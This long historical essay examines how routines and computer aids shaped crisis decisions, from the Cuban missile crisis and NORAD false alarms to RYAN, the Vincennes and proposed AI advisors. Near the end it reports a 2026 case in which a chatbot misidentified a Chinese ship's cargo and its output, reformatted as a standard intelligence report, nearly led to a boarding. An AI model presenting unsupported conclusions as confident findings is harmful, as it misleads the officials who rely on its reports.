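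But the crews did try to hide. Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missiles in Cuba, described their efforts in a top-secret report for the 51st Missile Division (1962). His men moved missiles only at night, wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorised Spanish. They also sent out decoy convoys and staged road accidents to keep people away. This fits Soviet doctrine, which treated deception as a skill for specialist officers to perfect, according to a history of the deployment published by the CIA.

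The camouflage at the sites failed for more specific reasons. The nets were the wrong colour for tropical plants, and Yesin says the army had designed them for conifer forests. Statsenko's men measured the palm groves and found about fifty trees per hectare, whose crowns covered only a sixteenth of the ground. Rain and humidity made the usual dug-in shelters impossible, so nearly 8,000 men lived in tents visible from the air. The missile units arrived last, in the rainy season, and because they had a deadline of 1 November, they hurried to get the launchers ready before they had finished hiding them.

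Statsenko had proposed better sites, on flat ground ringed by hills at least forty metres high. His superiors rejected one group because it lay under an international air route. They rejected another because it did not match the General Staff's written directive from Moscow, which they followed over the judgement of the officers who had inspected the ground.

Khrushchev believed that palm trees would hide the missiles. *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) traces this belief to Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. Biryuzov had toured Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that the trees would provide enough cover. Statsenko's team saw from the air that this was wrong and told their superiors, but the warning never reached Khrushchev. He received Biryuzov's confident conclusion without the evidence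 against it, much as March and Simon's idea of uncertainty absorption would suggest.

Secrecy made such mistakes harder to catch. Yesin says that only a few General Staff officers planned the deployment, none of them a missile specialist. The documents released in 2022 contain other signs of poor preparation. Troops complained of corroded equipment and failing generators from the spring onwards, and according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* collection, Moscow did not act until August.

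Both officers had a stake in the story. Statsenko was explaining a failure to the superiors he partly blamed for it, and Yesin wrote half a century later. But they agree on the nets, the palms and the haste, and Statsenko wrote within weeks. Routine still explains much about the sites, including the layout, the standard-issue nets and the rigid directive, but Allison was wrong to infer from the photographs that nobody had tried to hide the sites.

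### The strike plan and a week to think

Most members of the ExComm, including Kennedy, at first favoured a "surgical" air strike that would hit the missile sites and little else. The Air Force proposed a much larger one. In Allison's account, its planners started from an existing plan for a major attack on Cuba, so the strike also covered airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing Guantánamo. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", which implied that crews might move them before the bombs fell, so the planners called for heavy bombing over a wide area.

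On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked once more whether a surgical strike was possible. General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, would promise no better than 90 per cent success. Allison thought the choice then tipped towards a blockade because of the moral objection to a surprise attack, which critics in the ExComm called a Pearl Harbor in reverse, and the belief that a limited strike would not work. In the second week of the crisis analysts found that moving one of the missiles and setting it up again took six days. Planners then worked out a real surgical strike, and it became an option.

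This is probably the clearest example of a routine shaping a leader's options. A manual labelled the Soviet missiles "mobile", which made a small air strike look impossible during the days when Kennedy most wanted one. A planning tool that relied on the same label would have produced the same oversized plan more quickly.

Allison's further claim that the 90 per cent estimate was false is harder to defend. Better information about moving times would not have helped pilots hit missiles that nobody had found. Yesin, a participant, later claimed that American intelligence had located only five of the six missile units by 27 October. Even a 90 per cent success rate would have left intact two or three of the 24 launchers that Statsenko's division eventually made ready. Sweeney's caution may therefore have been good advice even if it rested on a bad premise.

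In another respect, an early strike was less dangerous than the ExComm could know. According to Statsenko's report, only one regiment was ready for combat on 20 October. Its warheads were in a depot 480 kilometres away, and it would have needed about 24 hours to fire. On the night of 26 October, the division moved those warheads to the launch area, which cut the time to ten hours. The risk of retaliation from Cuba therefore depended heavily on where the warheads were, which the CIA could not tell Kennedy.

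The advisers had time to change their minds. Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would not be ready to fire for about ten days, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* treats Kennedy's early decision not to be hurried as possibly momentous. Kennedy later doubted that he and his advisers would have chosen so prudently if the photographs had arrived a week later. Holland similarly argues that if the first sighting had been delayed by a week to ten days, it would have come with a judgement that some missiles were already able to fire.

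This remains a reasonable judgement rather than a finding, because nobody can rerun the week with a shorter deadline. Six days of argument among the most senior people in the government turned a majority away from bombing but didn't correct one wrong word in a manual. The advisers spent their time on strategy and morality, and only a specialist would have known to check how long the missiles took to move.

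### Orders in the hands of crews

Kennedy wanted the blockade to give Khrushchev time to think, while the Navy wanted to follow its standard procedures. In Allison's best-known scene, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went to the Navy's command room on 24 October and asked Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, what would happen at the first interception. Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and said it was all in there. McNamara replied that he didn't care what John Paul Jones, an eighteenth-century naval hero, would have done. Anderson finally suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

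Allison took the dialogue from a book by the journalist Elie Abel. Official records do little to confirm such exchanges. The National Security Archive notes that McNamara's calendar for these days does not show who said what at many of his meetings. It is credible that McNamara and Anderson disagreed about civilian control, but the exact words are weak evidence. According to the Navy's daily report, in the collection of the Naval History and Heritage Command, Anderson flew to Norfolk for a college football game on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, and had a direct line to the Atlantic Fleet's headquarters installed in his box.

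Allison also argued that the Navy had quietly ignored an order from Kennedy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. He inferred this from published reports of where sailors boarded a ship, and admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

A larger error is the story that Soviet ships stopped in front of the American line. Rusk remarked that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" and that the other side had blinked, and many histories repeated the story, including the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*. The historian Michael Dobbs corrected it in a posting for the National Security Archive. Naval intelligence logs show that the freighter *Kimovsk* had turned back the day before and was nowhere near the American warships when Rusk spoke, according to a review of Dobbs's book on the History News Network. The corrected version is more useful than the legend for a study of organisations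 because it shows the ExComm weighing the use of force on day-old information about a confrontation that had already ended.

Several other incidents arose from operations that neither leader was following closely:

- **The Vandenberg test.** On 26 October the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg in California over the Pacific, as part of its normal test schedule. Other missiles at the same base were by then on alert with nuclear warheads. The episode is known mainly from Sagan's research for *The Limits of Safety*. There is no known evidence that Soviet officers noticed the launch, so the danger lies in what they might have concluded.
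- **The stray U-2.** On 27 October a U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to escort it home. The flight itself is well established. The plane that had entered Soviet airspace on 30 August was on the same kind of mission, and that incident had helped to persuade Rusk to restrict flights over Cuba. Yet the sampling flights continued through the crisis.
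- **The U-2 shot down over Cuba.** On the same day Soviet missiles destroyed a U-2 and killed its pilot. Yesin names General Stepan Grechko, a deputy commander in Cuba, as the officer who gave the order. Statsenko's report shows how far even a secret document can mislead. Its main text credits the Cuban army, while its attachment indicates that the Soviet air defences did it.
- **The submarine B-59.** Also on 27 October, American ships used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes one of its officers, Vadim Orlov, who compared the noise to sitting in an iron barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly thought that war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare to fire. The hunt and the surfacing are on record,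 but the order and the argument that stopped it come from survivors' recollections many years later.

In an essay for the U.S. Institute of Peace, Dobbs argues that the real danger in 1962 came from unpredictable events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled. The incidents support both his argument and Allison's view that routines matter most when organisations carry out decisions. The missile test and the sampling flight went ahead because nobody thought to stop an ordinary programme, whereas Grechko made a deliberate decision under pressure, as did Savitsky, if Orlov is right. Central control was stronger in some places than others. In a passage that Current (2023) reprints, Radchenko and Zubok write that Soviet troops in Cuba had no authority to fire nuclear missiles at the United States without an order from Moscow.

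An AI advisor with a complete list of American military activity could have flagged that an adversary might misread the test and the sampling flight. But the Air Force would have had to enter both in a system that the ExComm's staff used, even though neither seemed related to Cuba in October 1962.

### An imaginary AI advisor in 1962 and 1973

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Berkoff, 1997) examines what an AI advisor would have changed in the Cuban missile crisis and the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and the United States raised its nuclear alert level. Russ Berkoff, a US Army major, wrote it as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

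Berkoff first used existing theories to list what helps and hinders good decisions by individuals, small groups and organisations. He then traced decisions at each level through both crises, looking at Kennedy, the ExComm and the Navy in 1962, and at Henry Kissinger, the crisis committee in Washington and the CIA in 1973. He then added an AI system and asked how it might have changed the decisions, including Kennedy's removal of the missiles from Turkey, the Navy's hunt for submarines, the position of the blockade line and Kissinger's delay in resupplying Israel. He concluded that the results "substantiate the value of AI", because it would improve decision-making and reduce the obstacles to it.

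The thesis is an early and unusually direct attempt to connect AI with organisational theory, and Berkoff asked some good questions. He expected politicians to try to use such a system for their own ends and engineers to build their biases into it. But the thesis is very weak evidence of what AI would do. Berkoff had no AI system to test. He described one that could think, reason and teach itself from a global network of knowledge, then judged how it would have performed. Defining the system this way almost guaranteed that he would find it helpful. He also knew how both crises had ended, and one of his stated aims was to persuade officials to fund the technology.

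Berkoff defended the method by arguing that severe, well-documented crises are hard tests for a theory. This is true for claims about what people did, which documents can contradict, but not for claims about what an imaginary AI system would have said. Historians can also revise the account on which the counterfactual depends. An analyst who trusted Allison's account of the late discovery of the missiles would have the AI system settle a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, when the larger problem was a decision by Rusk and Bundy that such a system might not have changed.

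A stronger version would give a real model only the reports that American analysts had on 19 September 1962, run it many times, and count how often it warned of missiles. It would also need comparison cases in which similar reports turned out to be false, since a system that always warned would be right about Cuba. The training text of current language models includes many accounts of the crisis, so a model that recognised Cuba, the freighters or the date could recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers would have to disguise the case or use a model trained only on text from before October 1962.

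## What earlier computer aids did to warning and command routines

Berkoff's AI system was hypothetical, but by 1979 warning officers were already using computers that turned raw data into an assessment, and crews on ships and at missile batteries later did too. People acted on these computers' output under pressure, so their use is the closest historical evidence on machine advice, although none of the computers produced written advice or arguments for a course of action.

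### The NORAD false alarms

Around 1980, NORAD's computers analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to those posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the data behind it.

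*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call for judging a warning. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated a signal. A threat assessment conference added senior commanders and began protective steps, such as readying airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, and nobody had ever convened one. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, but only four threat assessment conferences.

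One of the four took place on 9 November 1979. According to the U.S. Space Force, technicians had planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack appeared on the live screens instead, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles apparently on their way. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard.

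Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and that the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that they had judged the attack warning false in under six minutes. His memorandum, which White House aide William Odom (1979) passed on as *NORAD False Alarm*, concluded that "the systems worked as designed". According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD's own assessment came after eight minutes.

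The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the test software's data had moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and that engineers could not reproduce the failure. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. It also places on this date a well-known story in which an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning, but the story fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

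NORAD required staff to warn everyone concerned before connecting the test computer to the main system. It later built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Before the centre opened, test data was treated as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how a wrongly set switch in Australia let test data through on 6 March. Neither error led to a military reaction. For the second test, staff had notified every user 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so they recognised the error at once.

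The alarms of June 1980 came instead from a faulty chip in a communications computer. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

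On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within two minutes the duty officer had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first signal, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Soon afterwards, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a display listed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

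Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference had its own set procedures, and these led to another alert measure, the take-off of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The senators place the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, while NORAD's chronology puts it three minutes before his formal statement.

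Engineers installed a software patch to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce it. On 6 June the error returned, the patch missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the line-check message to no longer resemble an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. SAC rewrote its duty officer's instructions so that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

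### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He was contradicting the part of the system its designers trusted most, as they had been proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person.

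Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov did during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. In the popular version, he prevented a nuclear war. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his later statement that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Other evidence suggests that the computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically and that Petrov called his superiors to insist it was wrong. The fullest account, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, relies heavily on interviews with Petrov. A semi-official Russian history confirms that a serious false alarm took place that year, though it places it in July, and mentions a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. It does not settle what Petrov said on the telephone or how much his superiors relied on it.

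The claim that Petrov averted a war also assumes that Moscow would have launched missiles in response to a satellite warning. Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after an attack. At least three higher command centres would have reviewed the alarm, and the most drastic likely response was a preliminary order that made a later launch possible. Petrov made a good decision without knowing what the others would do, but the evidence doesn't show that avoiding war depended on him.

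### RYAN and the demand for indicators

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to recognise Western preparations for an attack, since satellites can detect one only after it has begun. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* dates the programme's start to 1981 and calls it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. KGB leaders worried about the Soviet economy and feared that the United States would attack once it had regained a large technological lead.

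One of the two purposes of the computer work was to measure the balance of power between the two sides. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, described a KGB model with "over 40,000 weighted elements", in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The model was supposed to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that striking first might be justified. According to the board, it put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power by 1984, with 40 per cent as the critical threshold. Such a figure depends on the weights that analysts gave to thousands of things that nobody can measure precisely, so it is less objective than it looks.

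The other purpose was to detect preparations for an attack from observable signs. A KGB catalogue of November 1984, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists the signs that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were to watch for. The list had 292 signs, according to an analysis that Strategic Study India (2014) reprinted.

KGB stations had earlier received orders to collect such signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983 Moscow told the London station to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to watch for changes in the price paid to blood donors, though British donors are not paid. Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues did not expect an attack but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them.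 The reports then made Moscow more alarmed.

This could happen without anybody lying. A computer that compares this month with last month needs the same observations, in the same form, at regular intervals, so headquarters issues a list of what to report. The list contains signs of an attack, so an officer can record a late meeting at the defence ministry but not that it was probably about the budget. An officer who keeps sending in blanks looks lazy, and one who questions the list is questioning his superiors' view of the enemy. The list therefore builds in what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, because the analyst in Moscow receives the observations without the doubts.

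Combining the reports can also produce false confidence. Suppose a sign appears in 60 per cent of weeks when a government is preparing for war and in 50 per cent of ordinary weeks. Seeing it should multiply the odds of war by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Ten independent signs of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. But if one large military exercise caused all ten, they would be little more informative than one, and a program that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the danger. These numbers are illustrative because the KGB's actual weights are not public.

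Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, discussed RYAN with KGB experts in August 1984, according to a note by the Stasi (1984), the East German security ministry. In his memoirs he called the work a burdensome waste of time but said orders from above were not open to discussion. His recollection supports Gordievsky's, but both men wrote after the Cold War ended, when it was easy to claim they had never believed in the threat.

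Historians also disagree about whether the computer system was working in 1983. The advisory board thought Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model at the time. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, concludes that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" by November 1983. Other research on the Stasi files suggests that the project began in 1979 as a study of computers in intelligence analysis, became operational in 1984 at the earliest and may never have been completed. The dates of Wolf's meeting and the catalogue fit this view. But KGB officers in London had their orders in February 1983, so if the later date is right, the KGB changed what its officers reported before it had a working computer system to process the reports.

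### Whether Able Archer nearly led to war

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some accounts rank its danger just behind that of the Cuban missile crisis. The advisory board's 1990 report supports this view most strongly. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, the board wrote that it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought some of their forces had prepared to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, the report described Soviet units moving nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, flying an unusual number of reconnaissance missions and raising their readiness until the exercise ended.

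In 1984, American intelligence had instead judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, though it acknowledged an elaborate Soviet reaction. Miles goes further and finds that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about Able Archer. A military may raise its readiness during an enemy exercise because it fears an attack or because it is following its own procedure for such exercises, and the movements alone can't show which. The Soviet leadership's own files would help, but they remain classified. The East German documents mostly do not discuss Able Archer, but that proves little because many of them date from 1984 or later.

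Miles's argument is more convincing about RYAN than about Soviet fear in general, because leaders can be afraid for reasons unrelated to a computer. Able Archer is therefore poor evidence that a computer's assessment nearly started a war. The evidence that RYAN distorted reporting is stronger, because it includes the instructions themselves.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Crews using automated weapons have much less time than intelligence officers. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar data and gave each aircraft a track number.

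The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains one source of the confusion. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The computer then merged this track with one from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, kept the frigate's number for the airliner, and gave 4474 to an American jet elsewhere. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but the airliner was climbing.

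David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, which did not carry Aegis, had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian. He did not send his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

The first leaked findings of the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed overwrought sailors who misread their radar data, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. This is partly fair, because the correct altitude was available. But the computer had reused a number that people were still using in conversation, and a tired crew could hardly be expected to notice. The error therefore lay partly in the routine for referring to the same aircraft in conversation and on the computer.

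During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had identified both aircraft as enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Patriot can engage targets largely automatically, but its crews can override it. The summary of *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of the system, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

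*Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the general who requested an Army study of Patriot crews was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". He had these concerns before the research began, so they should not count as findings. Hawley elsewhere says that 18 per cent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. With two such incidents, this implies only about eleven engagements, too few for a reliable error rate. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in that war a "substantial success". Crews had good reason to trust the system against missiles, and that may have made it harder to distrust it when the target was a friendly aircraft.

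### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked in June 1980, because people recognised the computer's error and prevented any irreversible action. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines. Bombers had only minutes to escape a real attack, and crews sent to their aircraft had not been ordered to attack. The outcome supports the senators, since officers kept control of the nuclear forces in each alarm and usually found the error within minutes.

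Sagan objects that the same events could have ended worse in other circumstances. A Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious political confrontation, might have made officers more willing to believe their screens. He also criticises the Pentagon for blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual when the design of the command system was at fault. The line-check message supports his argument, since NORAD had introduced it to make communications more reliable but it became the source of the false attack warning. The threat assessment conference that sent an aircraft into the air also supports his argument.

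GAO found in 1985 that false events were continuing after the repairs. It testified that year that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier incidents. Brown had also worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

Both readings are partly right. The safeguards prevented a nuclear response, but they also caused some of the alerts and prolonged others. The cases suggest that having a person in the loop helped most when that person could see independent evidence and had enough time to use it. At SAC and the Pentagon, officers had sensor data that did not pass through the faulty computer, and the false numbers were absurd. The crew of the *Vincennes* received a plausible answer about the wrong aircraft, and the one captain with a better view kept quiet. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, all selected because something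 went wrong, so it does not show how often such aids prevented mistakes.

Applying it to LLMs requires care because the older systems worked differently:

- They produced numbers, symbols and tracks. A display of 220 missiles that have already landed is obviously wrong if nothing has exploded, but a fluent false summary may contain nothing so absurd.
- Warning officers could compare the computer's output with data from satellites and radars. A staff officer reading an LLM's summary of fifty reports has no equivalent check unless somebody keeps the originals at hand and leaves time to read them.
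- Engineers eventually traced the June 1980 alarms to one component and a badly designed message. Because an LLM's false answers arise from its normal operation, there may be no faulty part to replace.
- RYAN needed observations in a fixed form. An LLM can read an ordinary report, including the sentence in which an officer says he doubts it, and could pass that doubt on. Its users would still have to ask for doubts and be willing to hear them.
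- The captain of the *Vincennes* could ask only for facts about a track. A user can ask an LLM to explain its assessment or argue against it, which may expose an error or make a wrong answer more persuasive.

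## Arguments about AI's effect on procedures, filtering and options

Unlike the warning computers of 1980, an LLM can redraft a plan or generate objections to it. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities would improve crisis decisions. Much of the debate comes from a project at the Australian National University, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with a grant from the Australian Department of Defence. Erskine, who led the project, presents the participants' conclusions as short policy briefs in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. One of the four problems the participants studied was whether AI would make organisations' existing faults worse.

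Assaad and Williams, two engineers in the project, write in *Technology and tactics* (2026) that they know of no state that uses AI decision-support systems when deciding whether to resort to force, except indirectly through intelligence work. Researchers have therefore deduced almost all of their arguments from psychology, engineering and past crises. These deductions can identify ways an AI advisor might help or harm, but they can't show how often either would happen.

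### Faster plans and hidden assumptions

Staffs often revise plans too slowly for a crisis, as the Kaiser found in 1914. Karina Vold, a philosopher who took part in the Australian project, describes a system that could speed up revisions. It would use data on the terrain, the weather, the state of enemy and friendly forces and the civilians at risk to rank the courses of action that fit the mission. Satellite images and weather data are easy to get, and an army should have accurate records of its own units. If a bridge fell or a squadron moved, the staff could run the ranking again instead of starting over.

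How much a fast AI planning tool would help depends on what delays the staff. If General von Staab was right about the German railways, Moltke lacked only a timetable, and such a tool might have supplied it. But it would not extend what Allison called the repertoire, since units would still have to practise anything new.

Vold also wants AI to monitor commanders for fatigue. US Army guidance warns that commanders start to leave out important instructions as an operation goes on, because they are tired and short of time. Wearable devices could track commanders' sleep, heart rate and reaction time and warn them when their judgement is likely to suffer. Vold admits that officers may see this as surveillance unless they agree to it. A simpler aid would compare each new order with earlier ones and point out what is missing, which requires no medical data.

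The case that AI advisors would do harm begins with their training data. Vold suggests doctrine, field manuals and records of past battles, and a model trained on these will also learn their mistakes. A specialist could have crossed out the word "mobile" in the manual that misled the Air Force's planners about the Soviet missiles in 1962. In a neural network, the same assumption would be spread over a very large number of numerical settings, so no one could cross it out in this way, and it would show only in the plans the network produced.

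But software can sometimes make assumptions easier to correct. If the planners had kept the missiles' moving time in a shared database, one correction would have reached every plan that used it, without anyone having to search through printed manuals. Assumptions are more likely to be hard to correct when a model has learned them from examples than when engineers have written them down.

Assaad and Williams illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system. One group of models compares sensor data with normal peacetime activity, and another looks for unusual items in intelligence files, news reports and transcripts. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third group of models that recommends how to use force. This third group predicts the adversary's movements from data that people collected and labelled for civilian purposes in peacetime. An adversary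 preparing for war behaves differently, so the predictions are likely to be worst when the leader needs them.

Old data can mislead even when it is accurate. Sensors, networks and human sources report with different delays, so a recommendation might combine a radar reading from the last minute with a diplomatic report from the previous day. Assaad and Williams point out that such a recommendation may not fit the current situation at all. Human staffs have this problem too, but an officer with both reports can usually see when each was made.

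Their remedy is a safety review by trained experts, which may end in a decision not to adopt the system. The review would also list events that require a new assessment. A sudden change in the adversary's behaviour would be an obvious one, but it may well happen during a crisis, when nobody has time to reassess the system.

An exercise could test both sides of this argument. The organisers would plant one outdated fact in the planning material, such as how long it takes to move a missile, and give half the staffs an AI planner. They would record how long each staff took to find the error and then ask units to carry out the revised plans. If the staffs with AI found the error later or less often, that would support the worry about hidden assumptions. If they found it sooner but the units could not carry out their plans, faster drafting would matter less than its supporters hope.

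### Reports that rise and doubts that disappear

An AI system could read every incoming report, including those a busy analyst would file as shipping reports, and connect scattered clues like those about missiles in western Cuba. But most scattered clues mean nothing, and a system that flagged every odd report would give the minister something like the CIA's five-inch file of false sightings. Judging such a system requires counting the false leads it raises as well as the true ones it recovers.

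In their brief for Erskine, the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make a more ambitious case, that AI could strengthen what they call leaders' "security dilemma sensibility". A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another. Leaders show this sensibility when they accept that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have helped to cause it. Wheeler and Holmes think AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. For example, an AI advisor could list a government's recent exercises and flights beside the adversary's alerts and prompt the government to consider whether its own activity might explain them.

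They support this with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. These have the same weakness as Berkoff's thesis, since the researchers had to imagine what the AI would say. Able Archer is also hard to use as evidence because historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Fear is only one possible motive, and an advisor that always attributed an adversary's actions to fear would be dangerously wrong if the adversary was preparing to attack.

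Wheeler and Holmes do not want AI to replace diplomacy. They warn that leaders who rely too heavily on data may neglect the personal contact through which adversaries come to trust each other. Their central claim could be tested on past crises for which archives now show what the adversary was thinking. Researchers would disguise the cases, include some in which the adversary was planning aggression, and ask officials with and without an AI advisor to explain the adversary's behaviour. The claim would fail if the advisor merely made officials more likely to attribute that behaviour to fear in every case, including those of planned aggression.

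The opposite worry is that AI will remove doubt from reports as they move up the hierarchy. The closest thing to a real example is an incident during the war with Iran in 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

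*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

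This is a new form of uncertainty absorption. Officers who receive a report in the standard format assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence in the standard way. Before AI, that was a fairly safe assumption because writing the report took effort and training. A chatbot can produce a report in the same format without that effort or training. An old safeguard remained, because officials could still go back to the original material and had enough time to do so.

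The account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct, or how often analysts make such mistakes without AI. If the sources are right, the incident shows that this failure can happen, but not that AI has made intelligence reports worse on average.

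Comparing whole reporting chains would come closer to an answer. Researchers could write raw reports with known degrees of confidence, pass them through several layers of summary by people or by AI, and ask readers at the top how sure they are of each finding. If the AI chain preserved the original doubts better than the human one, the argument from uncertainty absorption would count in favour of AI.

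The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) argue that even a perfect summary might not be enough. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they fear that AI will worsen known weaknesses of human judgement and overwhelm leaders with information. One such weakness is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is that an immediate aim, such as saving troops, can distract people from larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as ruined harvests and famine after a nuclear war.

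Slovic and Lin describe an exercise in which AI detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official, unsure what this means, takes it as a possible sign of preparation. The leader may then hear of a threat that the facts do not establish, even though the AI made no mistake. Such information can also arrive faster than anyone can digest it.

The overload argument is plausible but incomplete, because AI can also shorten what people have to read. Whether a leader ends up with more or less to read depends on how staff use the time AI saves. If analysts use it to write twice as many reports, the leader may have more to read. A ministry could measure this by counting the items that reach its senior officials before and after it adopts an AI summariser, and by checking how many of them the officials can later recall.

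### Two alarms from one model

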